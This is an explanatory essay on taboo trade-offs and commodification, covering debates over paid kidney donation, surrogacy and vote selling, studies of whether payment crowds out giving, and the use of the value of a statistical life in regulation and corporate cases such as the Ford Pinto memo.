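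The two kinds of redescription work differently, which counts against the cynical view that sacred values are a pretence and that people are happy to trade them as long as nobody says so. Suppose Robert lets Johnny die and keeps the million dollars, and the newspapers find out. If he truthfully explains that the money paid for doctors who saved three other children, then people who calm down have learned something relevant. They thought he had preferred money to a child, and now they know that he chose between children. Changing their minds is no more hypocritical than thinking better of someone who accepts the billionaire's offer in order to pay for her mother's operation.

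If Robert says only that he acted after a thorough analysis of costs and benefits, people learn nothing, but they may be less angry because the phrase doesn't remind them of Johnny. This is a failure of judgement that Robert can exploit, but it isn't hypocrisy either, since they haven't knowingly accepted anything they condemn. The charge of hypocrisy fits best when people know what is being exchanged and welcome a vague description because it lets them ignore the exchange. Fiske and Tetlock think this is common, since most of us limit what we spend on other people's safety and would rather not discuss it.

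One could separate these cases by showing people both descriptions together. People who had been misled should become angry again when they learn that "costs and benefits" meant a child's life and a million dollars, but those who had been persuaded by the point about the three other children should not.

The trade-offs that a community considers taboo also change over time. Before capitalism, a lord's ancestral land was sacred, but later he could sell it to pay his debts. Hiring a substitute to fight in your place, by contrast, became unacceptable in the United States between the Civil War and the First World War. Tetlock and colleagues therefore admit that "taboo" is slightly misleading, because it suggests an automatic and unreasoned aversion, while people can give reasons for refusing many of these trade-offs.

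People's reasons for objecting to a trade-off have some effect on how angry they are. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post, describes a survey in which 90 per cent of respondents opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Their main objections were that the rich would get the organs and the babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that there might be other ways to solve the shortage. Tetlock and colleagues report that people qualified their opposition to organ sales if they were convinced that the sales would save lives, that the poor would get help buying organs, and that nobody would have to sell one out of need. In an earlier study by Jennifer Lerner and others, people were also less outraged by such markets after hearing that everyone involved was reasonably well off. But the effect was not large, so the fear of exploiting the poor probably explains only part of the outrage.

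## What should not be for sale

Some people who object to a market in organs fear that only the desperate would sell, while others would object even if every seller were well off. Philosophers who write about commodification, or treating something as if it can be bought and sold, try to work out which of these objections are sound.

Putting something on the market usually means accepting what *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) calls market norms, such as self-interest, exclusivity and ability to pay. A car dealer may think only of his profit, the buyer may keep everyone else out of her car, and people who can't afford a car go without. Few people object to these norms for cars, but many object to applying them to kidneys.

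Kidneys are a good test case because banning their sale also does serious harm. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys*, report that about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney. Patients spent an average of around four and a half years on dialysis while they waited, and several thousand died each year without finding a donor. Most healthy people can live with one kidney, but the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids Americans to sell the other. In 2019, Iran was the only country that allowed payment. The economist Alvin Roth calls such exchanges repugnant transactions, meaning that the parties want to trade but others think they should not be allowed to.

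### Blocked exchanges

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer uses the term "blocked exchanges" for the things that money can't buy in a given society. The blog post *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019) summarises his list. Nobody may buy a human being, a political office, or an exemption from military service or jury duty. Citizens cannot sell their votes, and officials cannot sell their decisions. Criminal justice, free speech, the right to marry, police protection and basic schooling are not for sale either. The list also includes love, friendship and prizes such as the Pulitzer.

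Walzer worries mainly that money could buy every other good. Suppose an inventor grows rich by selling a better mousetrap. If she can only buy a yacht and finer clothes, her neighbours lose little by her success. If she can also buy a seat in parliament, a favourable verdict and an earlier heart operation, being good at selling mousetraps gives her power over other people in every part of their lives. Walzer wants each good to be distributed by its own standard, with medicine going to the sick, for example, and office to the qualified. Under this arrangement, which he calls complex equality, people may be unequal within each sphere, but an advantage in one does not carry over into the others.

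He does not want to abolish markets. He holds that "the morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar", and he thinks the inventor may fairly enjoy her profits.

Walzer decides which standard applies to a good by asking what the good means in the society concerned. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz thinks this fails as a general basis for limiting markets, because people disagree about what goods mean. Many Americans believe that the state should provide health care only where the market fails, such as for the old and the disabled. Telling them that the meaning of medicine requires equal treatment is no use, since that is what they dispute. Ronald Dworkin raised a similar objection in *The New York Review of Books*, asking whether we can tell from the social meaning of medicine if elective surgery must be free.

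Walzer replied, also in The New York Review of Books, that he was relying partly on Americans' decision to pay for some people's medical care, but not everyone's, from common funds. This is a better argument, because a community that treats medicine as a public responsibility needs a reason for leaving some members out. But it is about fairness between citizens, and someone could accept it without any view about what medicine means. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, also thinks Walzer was wrong to classify goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money, and urges people to question the meanings they have inherited.

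Dworkin also pointed out that wealth influences politics mostly by buying television time, not votes. A society could therefore block every exchange on Walzer's list and still let money turn into political power.

### Radin on personhood

In *Contested Commodities* (1996), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin starts from the idea that some possessions are part of who a person is. Insurance money fully compensates a jeweller for a stolen ring, but it doesn't compensate a widow for losing her wedding ring. Radin thinks that people's bodies, sexuality and work are even closer to them, and that thinking of these as detachable possessions damages people's understanding of themselves. As Satz explains, Radin would block, or at least heavily regulate, markets in such things, guided by our best understanding of human flourishing.

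Radin also argues that a thing can be partly for sale. In what she calls incomplete commodification, money changes hands but law and custom restrict the market. A nurse sells her labour, for example, but she cannot bargain away her right to a safe workplace, and both she and her patients may see her kindness as more than part of the job. Radin proposed a similar arrangement for prostitution, which would stop punishing people who sell sex but ban brokers and advertising.

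She favours such half-measures because of a problem she calls the double bind. Stopping a poor man from selling his kidney denies him money he needs, but allowing the sale may encourage everyone to see the bodies of the poor as a resource for the rich. The best solution would be to end his poverty, but until then both policies may harm him. A fixed public payment for kidneys, with no bidding, would be one kind of incomplete commodification.

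### Paid surrogacy

In commercial surrogacy, a couple pays a woman to carry a child and give it up at birth. The political philosopher Michael Sandel (1998) discusses the best-known dispute, the Baby M case, in *What Money Can't Buy*. Mary Beth Whitehead agreed to bear a child for William and Elizabeth Stern, using William's sperm. Like a product guarantee, the contract allowed the Sterns to refuse the baby if it was born abnormal. Whitehead changed her mind and fled to Florida with the baby. A lower court in New Jersey upheld the contract, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down, calling it the sale of a child or, at the very least, of a mother's right to her child. It gave Mr Stern custody but recognised Whitehead as the legal mother, with visiting rights.

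Elizabeth Anderson argued against commercial surrogacy contracts in *Is Women's Labor a Commodity?* (1990), using her distinction between ways of valuing. She holds that parents have rights over a child in trust, for the child's benefit, so a mother who conceives a child in order to give up those rights for a fee treats them as her property. Anderson also thinks the contract degrades the mother. Most jobs require people to work regardless of how they feel, but this one requires a woman to suppress her love for the child she is carrying because that love threatens the deal.

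A defender of paid surrogacy might answer that couples like the Sterns want a child to love, and that nobody accuses parents of buying a baby when they pay a fertility clinic. This is a good reply to the worry that the couple will treat the child as merchandise, but Anderson objects to how the mother gives up her claim to the child. Anderson's argument about suppressed love is more open to doubt, because it depends on how a particular woman experiences pregnancy, and some surrogates may never come to think of the child as theirs.

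Others doubt that the mother's consent is fully informed. The Sterns' lawyers replied that Whitehead already had children and knew what pregnancy involved. But as Sandel says, bearing a child to raise as your own doesn't necessarily teach you what it would be like to bear one and give it up for money.

Sandel compares surrogacy with the business of Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia who secretly sold some 200 babies between 1951 and 1965. One Ohio couple paid him $1,000 for a daughter and a fake birth certificate. Hicks also performed illegal abortions, and sometimes persuaded young women to continue their pregnancies and let him sell the babies. Sandel finds it hard to condemn him, because he found loving parents for unwanted children. A surrogacy broker, by contrast, arranges for a woman to conceive a child in order to give it up, and in the 1990s typically charged $15,000.

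### Fairness and corruption

Sandel's main contribution is to separate two objections that people often treat as one. The first is that circumstances can force people into a sale they have agreed to, as when a peasant sells a kidney or a cornea to feed his starving family. Sandel called this the argument from coercion in 1998 and later the argument from fairness. The second, the argument from corruption, is that buying and selling some goods degrades them.

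Sandel separates the fairness and corruption objections by imagining a society without severe poverty or inequality. Nobody there would sell a kidney out of desperation, so the fairness objection would disappear. But if selling body parts is degrading in itself, the corruption objection would still apply, equally to rich and poor sellers. Sandel thinks corruption is the more fundamental objection. He adds that even if a sale is wrong, the state should not necessarily ban it, because a ban may do more harm than the sale.

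It is hard to say what a kidney sale corrupts. Money cannot buy real friendship, but a kidney works equally well whether the patient bought it or received it as a gift. The sale must therefore degrade something else, such as people's respect for the body or their willingness to give. In *The Egalitarian Intuition* (Boston Review), Satz says that worrying about corruption gives little guidance on where to use markets, except for the few goods that a sale destroys, such as friendship. She also notes that a religious person can buy a Bible without thinking the price expresses its worth.

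### Satz's tests for a noxious market

Satz's own theory is mainly about how a market affects the people in it. In *Noxious Markets*, a chapter of her book, she gives four tests. A market that does badly enough on one or more of them may be noxious.

- **Weak agency:** People do not understand what they are agreeing to, or someone else agrees on their behalf, as when parents hire out a child.
- **Vulnerability:** One side is so desperate that it will accept almost any terms.
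- **Extreme harm to individuals:** The market leaves people destitute, or unable to meet other basic needs.
- **Extreme harm to society:** The market undermines the conditions people need to deal with one another as equals, without begging or pushing others around.

The tests apply to markets in any good. Many people abhor the trade in blood diamonds, for example, because it pays for civil wars, not because of what diamonds symbolize. Satz makes a similar point about a leaked memo by Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank. Summers reasoned that illness costs least where wages are lowest, so the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the poorest countries was "impeccable". The memo caused an outcry. But someone outraged by it could consistently accept companies trading pollution permits within the United States, so the outrage need not have come from a belief that pollution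 should never have a price.

Satz also applies the tests to votes. The economist James Tobin joked that any good graduate student could prove that trading votes benefits both buyers and sellers. Satz accepts that both sides may gain, but she thinks a democracy loses its legitimacy if some citizens can buy others' share of power.

She is more cautious about kidneys. She notes that some people think only the desperate would sell one, in which case the sellers' vulnerability would make the market noxious. But she says the case for blocking the market would presumably look weaker if sales greatly increased the supply. Her tests identify what matters in such a decision but don't set how bad a market must be to justify a ban. They also leave Radin's double bind unresolved, because the seller's desperation is a reason both to worry about the price he accepts and to let him sell.

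These theories disagree most clearly when we change the terms of the sale. Suppose a poor man sells his kidney directly to a rich patient. Now suppose a public agency pays a financially secure donor who understands the risks, and gives the kidney to the patient who needs it most.

| View | Main problem with the private sale | Does the problem remain when the agency pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Walzer | Money decides who gets medical care | No, because need decides |
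| Radin | The seller treats part of himself as a detachable possession | Partly, but regulation limits it |
| Anderson | The buyer values another person's body as something to use | It depends on whether the payment expresses thanks or buys an organ |
| Fairness objection | Poverty forces the seller's hand | No |
| Corruption objection | The sale degrades the human body | Yes |
| Satz | The seller is desperate and may come to serious harm | Mostly not |

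Much of the opposition to kidney sales is therefore to a particular kind of sale. Only the corruption objection applies fully to both arrangements.

### What you may do for free

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think no good is inherently unfit for sale. In *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, which contains excerpts from their book *Markets without Limits*, they argue that a market never makes an otherwise permissible act wrong. On their view, selling child pornography is wrong because nobody should have it at all. Sandel worries that parents might sell the right to name their children, and that some child will be named Pepsi Peterson. Brennan and Jaworski reply that if the name is humiliating, parents shouldn't choose it for free either. They compare their opponents to someone who argues that hats have moral limits because it is wrong to lie, cheat or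 steal while wearing one.

Brennan and Jaworski allow exceptions that depend on special circumstances. Kevin may not sell his vintage camera if he has promised his wife to keep it, but this doesn't show that cameras should not be for sale. Their thesis is also compatible with heavy regulation. Brennan and Jaworski (2021) restate it as the claim that, for anything people may give away, some realistic way of structuring a market makes selling it permissible. Many opponents of private kidney sales could agree with this claim about kidneys if they would accept payment by a public agency.

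The exception for special circumstances may concede too much. A judge may rule for the plaintiff, but may not take the plaintiff's money to do so. Brennan and Jaworski could explain this by saying that the judge already has a duty to be impartial. But Walzer could say that voters have a similar duty, and Anderson that mothers have one towards their children. If so, the special circumstances apply to everyone who has the good, and it makes little difference whether we call the limit inherent.

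One person who sells her vote for $100 hardly affects an election, and she might have voted the same way as a favour to a friend. But a large market in votes could let a few rich people choose the government. They could not do this by asking for favours, so the harm comes from the market.

### Whether money has to mean disrespect

Brennan and Jaworski's main argument is against what they call semiotic, or symbolic, objections to markets. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015), they distinguish three. The first is that selling a thing shows that the seller values it only as a means to something else. The second is that selling it communicates disrespect, whatever the seller thinks. The third is that money makes a close relationship distant and impersonal.

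Brennan and Jaworski reply that societies invent the meaning of money, as they invent the meanings of words, and can change it when it does harm. If an infant died whenever someone said "I respect you as an end in yourself", people should find another way to express respect. According to Brennan and Jaworski, people once objected to life insurance and anaesthesia because of what they seemed to express, but got over it. A culture that sees life insurance as a wish to profit from death leaves widows and orphans to depend on charity.

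They apply this to kidneys by setting aside every other objection and supposing that a market saves hundreds of thousands of lives a year, makes poor people richer and exploits nobody. If selling a kidney still expresses disrespect for the body, they conclude that something is wrong with our conventions, not with the market. They think an individual may justifiably ignore the convention if people cannot change it.

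This is a strong argument against anyone who would let patients die to preserve a symbol. But as *Satz and Semiotics* argues, Brennan and Jaworski were wrong to count Satz among those who object on symbolic grounds. She explicitly rejects arguments based on the meaning of goods, and her concern about desperate sellers would remain even if everyone came to see kidney sales as a mark of respect.

Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, grants that market symbols vary between cultures and matter less than the benefits of markets. He argues that expressive objections survive this because they concern people's normative stances, not symbols. For example, a man who would sell his daughter's hand in marriage to the highest bidder has the wrong attitude to her even if his neighbours see nothing disrespectful in it. We could change what the payment symbolises without changing his reasons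 for taking it.

Jacob Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that buying something expresses a preference for it, and that no convention can remove this meaning. Brennan and Jaworski sold acknowledgements in one of their books. Sparks would not want to buy one, because the kind he values is an author's thanks for real help, which nobody can sell. Admiration, gratitude and love are responses to particular reasons, and a payment is the wrong sort of reason. A person who regularly buys imitations of these when the real ones are available shows that he prefers the imitations.

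Sparks admits that the argument is weaker when the real thing is unavailable or very hard to get. A politician might say that she would love the voters' true approval but needs to be sure of winning. Sparks answers that a society that allows votes to be sold may still express the wrong attitude to approval, even if the politician does not. His argument has little force against kidney sales, because a patient who buys a kidney after waiting four years for a donated one does not show that she prefers to buy.

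Another answer returns to Raz's worry about comparison. Jonker reports the philosopher Booth's argument that anyone who accepts a market price communicates, whatever the local conventions, that the good is open to comparison in this way. Booth may be right that the buyer has accepted some comparison, but Satz's example of the Bible suggests that it can be a modest one. The buyer has to decide that she would rather have the Bible than the ten dollars, and she can do so while thinking that its true worth is beyond any price.

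### Whether payment drives out giving

Some objections to markets include predictions about their effects. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, which relied on unpaid blood donors, with the United States, which bought some of its blood. He argued that a market changes blood from a "gift of life" into its cash equivalent, so fewer people give freely, an effect economists call crowding out. He also argued that bought blood is lower in quality because people who need the money have a reason to hide an illness.

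The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of payment. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim came closer to isolating it in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), which examined nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and included a field experiment. Rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them more. The share of would-be donors who were ineligible did not rise. However, a substantial part of the increase came from donors who had left neighbouring drives that offered no reward.

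In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), the same economists randomly offered people gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 to give blood. People were again more likely to donate, especially for the larger amounts, though some donors only changed where or when they gave. The researchers found no long-term effect, which counts against the fear that a reward permanently destroys the willingness to give. Still, giving an established volunteer a gift card is very different from the commercial trade that Titmuss criticised, which attracted people who needed the cash.

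Crowding out sometimes happens. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered Swedish students about $7 to take the health examination required of new blood donors. The offer reduced the share of women who agreed by almost half, but had no significant effect on men. When students could give the money to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared. This suggests that some women did not want to seem or feel motivated by money.

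The best-known example is *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents ten shekels, then worth less than three dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine was dropped. There was no such increase at the four centres without a fine.

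Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teachers' extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In Fiske and Tetlock's terms, the fine moved lateness into market pricing. Another explanation is that parents had feared a worse penalty and learned from the fine that lateness cost very little. Either way, abolishing a price may not restore the earlier behaviour. Anyone who proposes a trial of paying kidney donors should therefore ask what will happen to unpaid donation when the trial ends.

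### How many more transplants

Elias and colleagues asked whether the public would accept paying kidney donors if this increased the number of transplants. They surveyed 2,666 Americans, chosen to match the adult population in age, sex, race and education. Each participant read about one of eight payment systems, which varied in the form of payment (cash, or an alternative such as tax credits or tuition vouchers), the amount ($30,000 or $100,000) and the payer (a public agency or the patient). Participants then chose between this system and the existing ban five times, as the hypothetical number of transplants under the system rose from about 19,000 a year, the level at the time, to 38,000, enough to meet the annual need.

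On average, 57 per cent supported payment even if it produced no extra transplants, and about 70 per cent supported it if it met the whole need for transplants. About 46 per cent favoured payment at every level of gain in transplants, 21 per cent opposed it at every level, and 18 per cent switched from opposing it to supporting it once the gain was large enough. In Ercolano (2019), Macis describes this last group as people who dislike paying donors but will accept it if it saves many lives. Almost 40 per cent of them switched at the first increase in transplants, and 15 per cent only when payment would meet the whole need.

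Participants cared much more about who paid than about how much. If a public agency paid, support rose from 64 per cent with no extra transplants to 77 per cent with the largest increase. If the patient paid, it rose from 49 to 63 per cent. Neither the amount nor the choice between cash and other benefits made a significant difference to support. An earlier experiment by Elias, Lacetera and Macis, reported in *Efficiency-Morality Trade-Offs in Repugnant Transactions*, found that the median respondent would accept public payments if they raised the kidney supply by six points, but private payments only if they raised it by thirty.

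The researchers also had about half of the participants rate the systems on six moral principles, including exploitation, human dignity and fairness. The main objection to payment by patients was that it would be unfair to other patients. This is closer to Walzer's worry about money buying medical care than to Sandel's example of the starving peasant. Participants thought cash was worse for human dignity than tax credits or vouchers. Someone who believes that any payment for an organ degrades the body should see little difference between these, so many people's concern for dignity seems to depend on how the payment is made.

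Elias and colleagues added a test with real money because hypothetical answers have no financial consequences. They offered participants an extra dollar for allowing a one-dollar donation to a foundation that supports more compensation for donors. Only 21 per cent of those who always opposed payment agreed, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Many opponents thus gave up a dollar rather than help the cause, but the sum was too small to show whether they would give up much more.

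Another possible problem is that everyone saw the five levels in rising order, which may have led some people to change their minds to be consistent. However, the average effect was very similar in a separate survey that showed each person only one level. Thinking about morality first had a modest effect. A ten-point increase in transplants raised support by about two points among people who had rated the moral principles, and by about three among those who had not.

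### What a trial could settle

American law forbids paying for a kidney, so nobody in the United States can yet observe how people respond to a legal offer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, backed a bill by the congressmen Matt Cartwright and Joe Wilson that would have authorised government-run pilot studies. In 2025, members of Congress reintroduced a more specific proposal, the End Kidney Deaths Act, which would give a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to people who donate a kidney to a stranger.

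The proposal resembles the systems that the public likes best. The government would pay, donors would receive a tax credit instead of immediate cash, and patients would not bid against one another. When Elias and colleagues described a $30,000 noncash payment from a public agency, only 10 per cent of participants opposed it at every level of supply. Spreading the credit over five years also makes it less useful to someone who needs money this week. This only partly answers the fairness objection, because $50,000 will still tempt a poor person more than a rich one.

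A trial could test several of the arguments against payment. It could show whether unpaid donors withdraw, whether paid donors are mostly poor, how well they understood the operation beforehand and how many regret it later. These findings would bear directly on Titmuss's predictions and on three of Satz's tests (weak agency, vulnerability and harm to individuals). They would not determine how many extra transplants could justify a given number of donors who regret the operation.

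Evidence can test only part of the corruption objection. If Sandel's worry is that payment will make people value the body less, researchers could look for a change in attitudes after a trial of paying donors. But someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to pay for part of a human being need not predict any such change, and would object to the trial as well as the policy because both pay donors.

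## Putting a price on lives in public policy

Governments face a choice like the one about paid kidney donation whenever they set a safety standard. Stronger car roofs and cleaner power stations save lives, but they cost money that people could spend on something else. To decide how much safety to require, many agencies use the value of a statistical life, the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them.

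Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from wages. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that economists measure the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, after allowing for other differences between the jobs and the workers. If each worker receives an extra $910 a year for an added 1-in-10,000 risk of dying that year, 10,000 workers together receive $9.1 million for the one death expected among them.

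The value of a statistical life applies to small risks, before anyone knows who will die. A worker who accepts $100 for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would not let someone kill her for $10 million, money she could never spend. The figure also doesn't determine when rescuers should stop looking for a particular child lost on a mountain. In Raz's terms, the worker makes an indirect exchange, like someone who moves away for a better job and loses a friend.

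The figure also doesn't measure what a person earns or contributes. Economists once valued lives by lost wages or life insurance, but Baron notes that these measures leave out what a life is worth to the person living it. If lives were valued only by lost wages, a pensioner's life would be valued at zero.

### The price implied by a refusal

Officials who refuse to put a price on life still have to decide which safety measures to pay for. If an agency funds every measure that costs up to $3 million per life saved and rejects everything more expensive, it has in effect priced a life at $3 million. Officials who never discuss the price may also set very different prices in different places.

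If one programme saves a life for every $2 million it spends and another saves a life for every $50 million, moving $100 million from the second to the first would save fifty lives and lose two. This compares lives with lives, so nobody has to say what a life is worth in money. In Tetlock's terms, the choice is tragic rather than taboo. The choice would be taboo if officials were deciding whether to spend another $100 million on safety or return it to taxpayers.

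Refusing to put a price on lives can backfire, as a dispute in 1982 shows. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on warning workers about hazardous chemicals. It considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical bills that the rule would prevent. By that measure, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. A second analysis valued each death the rule was expected to prevent at $3 million, roughly ten times the earlier figure. The benefits then exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule.

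However, an implied price doesn't show what officials believe a life is worth, just as an emergency-room doctor who goes home to dinner hasn't put a price on her patients. An agency may also have a good reason to spend more on some lives than on others. For example, if the expensive programme protects people whom the government exposed to radiation, the government may owe them more than it owes the general public. Faced with the argument, officials then have to explain why that debt justifies 48 more deaths, which they could otherwise avoid discussing.

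### Wealth, consent and expression

Willingness to pay depends on wealth. If a rich man would pay $200 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death and a poor man could afford only $50, the value of a statistical life is $20 million for the first and $5 million for the second. An agency that used both figures would protect rich neighbourhoods first, by much the same logic as the Summers memo on toxic waste. American agencies instead use one average for everybody. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once tested figures that valued people over 65 at 37 per cent less, but dropped them after a public outcry over the "senior discount".

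Using a single average value for every life avoids the charge of unequal treatment. But when a safety rule raises the price of cars, poor buyers have to pay for more safety than they would have chosen, and may have to give up something they need more. The average is easier to defend when someone other than the people protected pays, as when a factory has to clean up the air its neighbours breathe.

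It is also doubtful that workers consent to the risks from which economists derive the figure. They may not know how dangerous a job is, or may have no better offer. Anderson adds that a miner may take the job to feed his children and not see himself as selling his safety. Defenders can reply that agencies use the figure to decide how much to spend on protecting people, not to justify exposing them to danger. They can add that if desperate workers accept too little extra pay for risk, agencies should use a higher figure, because dropping the figure would not protect anyone.

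Surveys can do without labour-market data by asking people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk, but the answers barely depend on the size of the reduction. Baron describes a study of car safety devices by Michael Jones-Lee and others, in which people would pay only about 20 per cent more to cut a risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. If someone would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger, the first answer implies that the value of a statistical life is $2.5 million, and the second implies $1 million. This is a more serious problem for the method than most moral objections, because an agency could get almost any figure by choosing which question to ask.

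Anderson also objects to what a public calculation expresses. Someone who drives to a restaurant takes a small risk for her own pleasure, and few people would say she has put a price on her life. But a government that leaves a junction unlit because lighting costs too much is deciding for the people who may die there. Anderson thinks citizens should settle such questions by discussing what they owe one another, rather than by adding up what each would pay as a consumer.

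Defenders of cost–benefit analysis can answer that publishing one figure for everybody treats citizens as equals, and that people can challenge a figure they can see. Letting 48 more people die to avoid an unseemly calculation also does not seem to respect them. This is a good reply to anyone who would forbid the calculation, but not to Anderson's complaint about officials who decide by the total alone. The total does not show whether every available option is seriously wrong, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls the tragic question.

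### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known case of a company pricing lives is the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s, but the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of the usual story is wrong. In that story, Ford knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision, but didn't fix it because the company had calculated that paying for the deaths would cost less than making an $11 repair to each car.

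Ford's engineers wrote the memo in 1973, more than two years after the Pinto went on sale. Viscusi notes that it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford prepared it in anticipation of a federal safety regulation. According to the legal blog Overlawyered, Schwartz found that the memo concerned American cars in general. The memo's figures support this. At $11 per vehicle, its total cost of $137.5 million would cover 12.5 million vehicles, while the 1978 recall of the Pinto and a sister model involved about 1.4 million.

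The memo set this cost against benefits of $49.6 million, valuing each death at $200,000. Ford took that value from the federal traffic safety agency's estimates of what accidents cost society. The figure was far too low because it consisted mostly of lost earnings, but Ford did not invent it to save money on the Pinto.

The car's safety record was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports figures from Schwartz's article of 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. The Pinto seems to have had a somewhat higher rate of fatal fires after rear-end collisions than its rivals, though the comparison is unreliable. It also failed rear-end crash tests that the Chevrolet Vega passed.

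So Ford may still deserve blame for the tank, but not for the cold-blooded calculation in the usual story. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue from original documents and interviews that nobody ever decided to sell an unsafe car. They see the Pinto as the routine product of separate departments doing their own jobs, which suggests that forbidding such calculations would not have prevented the design.

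The jury in the main lawsuit ordered Ford to compensate the victims and pay $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, according to the appeal opinion in Open Casebook's *Punitive Damages*.

General Motors suffered more from a real memo of this kind. In 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey estimated that preventing all deaths from fuel-fed fires was worth $2.20 per new car, again at $200,000 a life, though he added that a human fatality was "really beyond value, subjectively". In 1999, lawyers for six people severely burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used his memo against the company and said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, later reduced to around $1 billion, and one juror complained that to the company "we're just like numbers".

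Viscusi replies that the problem was the low value placed on each life. On Ivey's estimates, moving the tank was worth the cost if a life was valued at more than about $780,000, and economists at the time of the trial put the value at around $7 million.

### How jurors judge a firm that calculates

If the low figures were what offended jurors, a company that valued lives properly should fare better. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) tested this with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a car. In the cases compared here, the company had not made the change. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since altered its designs. Participants read standard legal instructions, then decided whether to add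 punitive damages and how much.

The versions differed in whether the company had analysed the risk and in how it had valued a life. A follow-up with 206 people added the last two versions below.

| What the company had done | Share who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
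| Valued each life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Had an analysis by a staff engineer but ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

Participants punished the company much more heavily when it used the regulator's figure. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's figure as an anchor, which they felt they had to exceed to make the company take more care. He also thinks jurors compare a cheap part with a dead person, and forget the many cars in which the part would have made no difference. The victim appears in court "as a person, not a probability", as the judge Frank Easterbrook wrote of a passenger injured on an escalator.

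In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist MacCoun doubts that the result comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an accident, how predictable it was. Everyone in the experiment knew about the same accident, and Viscusi varied only the reasons for the company's decision. MacCoun therefore thinks ordinary ideas of blame may conflict with risk analysis at a deeper level.

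The versions also differed in what the company knew. The company that made no analysis thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one. The others had estimated the deaths and gone ahead. People generally blame others more for harms they foresaw than for harms they didn't, so participants may have punished the companies for knowing about the deaths rather than for pricing them. A fairer test would include a company that accurately predicted ten deaths and rejected the change without putting a value on the lives. Still, knowledge alone doesn't explain why participants gave heavier penalties when the company set a higher value per life.

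Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticises a book of mock-jury research that Viscusi co-wrote. He objects that the cases were very brief and favoured the plaintiff, that defendants could not argue for a smaller award, and that Exxon, which was fighting a huge punitive award, paid for much of the research. These are good reasons to distrust the dollar amounts as forecasts of real verdicts. They matter less for the comparison between versions, because all but one omitted the defence's case. In the exception, the company explained itself.

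Companies can avoid such punishment by not calculating. In 2014, the government fined General Motors $35 million for failing to report a faulty ignition switch. The company's 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety studies of the switch, and managers had told employees to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi thinks General Motors had learned from earlier verdicts that analysis was dangerous, although he infers this from the pattern of events. In 2007, the company had estimated that a recall would cost about $100 million. It later linked the switch to 124 deaths. At the government's value of a statistical life, preventing them would have been worth more than $1.1 billion.

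### Hiding the choice

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt explain how societies also avoid open calculation when a good that people need to survive is scarce. A society decides how much of the good to provide, such as how many kidney machines to buy, and then separately decides who will receive it. Keeping these decisions apart helps people go on believing that life is priceless. A hospital can allocate its machines scrupulously by medical need, while people forget that the shortage of machines was also a choice.

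Calabresi and Bobbitt describe four basic ways to decide who gets a scarce good. A market favours the rich. An accountable political body has to state openly why one person should live and another die. A lottery treats everyone alike but ignores differences that people care about, such as whether a patient has young children. Custom lets a society allocate the good without appearing to choose, but it stops working once people notice who keeps losing. Societies can also leave the decision to bodies like juries, which represent the community and don't have to give reasons.

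Every method violates something people value, so a society tends to use one until its faults become intolerable and then switch to another. Kidney dialysis in the United States followed this pattern. In the early 1960s, a committee of citizens in Seattle chose which patients would get the few available places, considering factors such as income, dependants and church attendance. Press reports of this appalled many people. In 1972, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it. This ended the choice between kidney patients, but Congress made no such promise to people with other fatal diseases.

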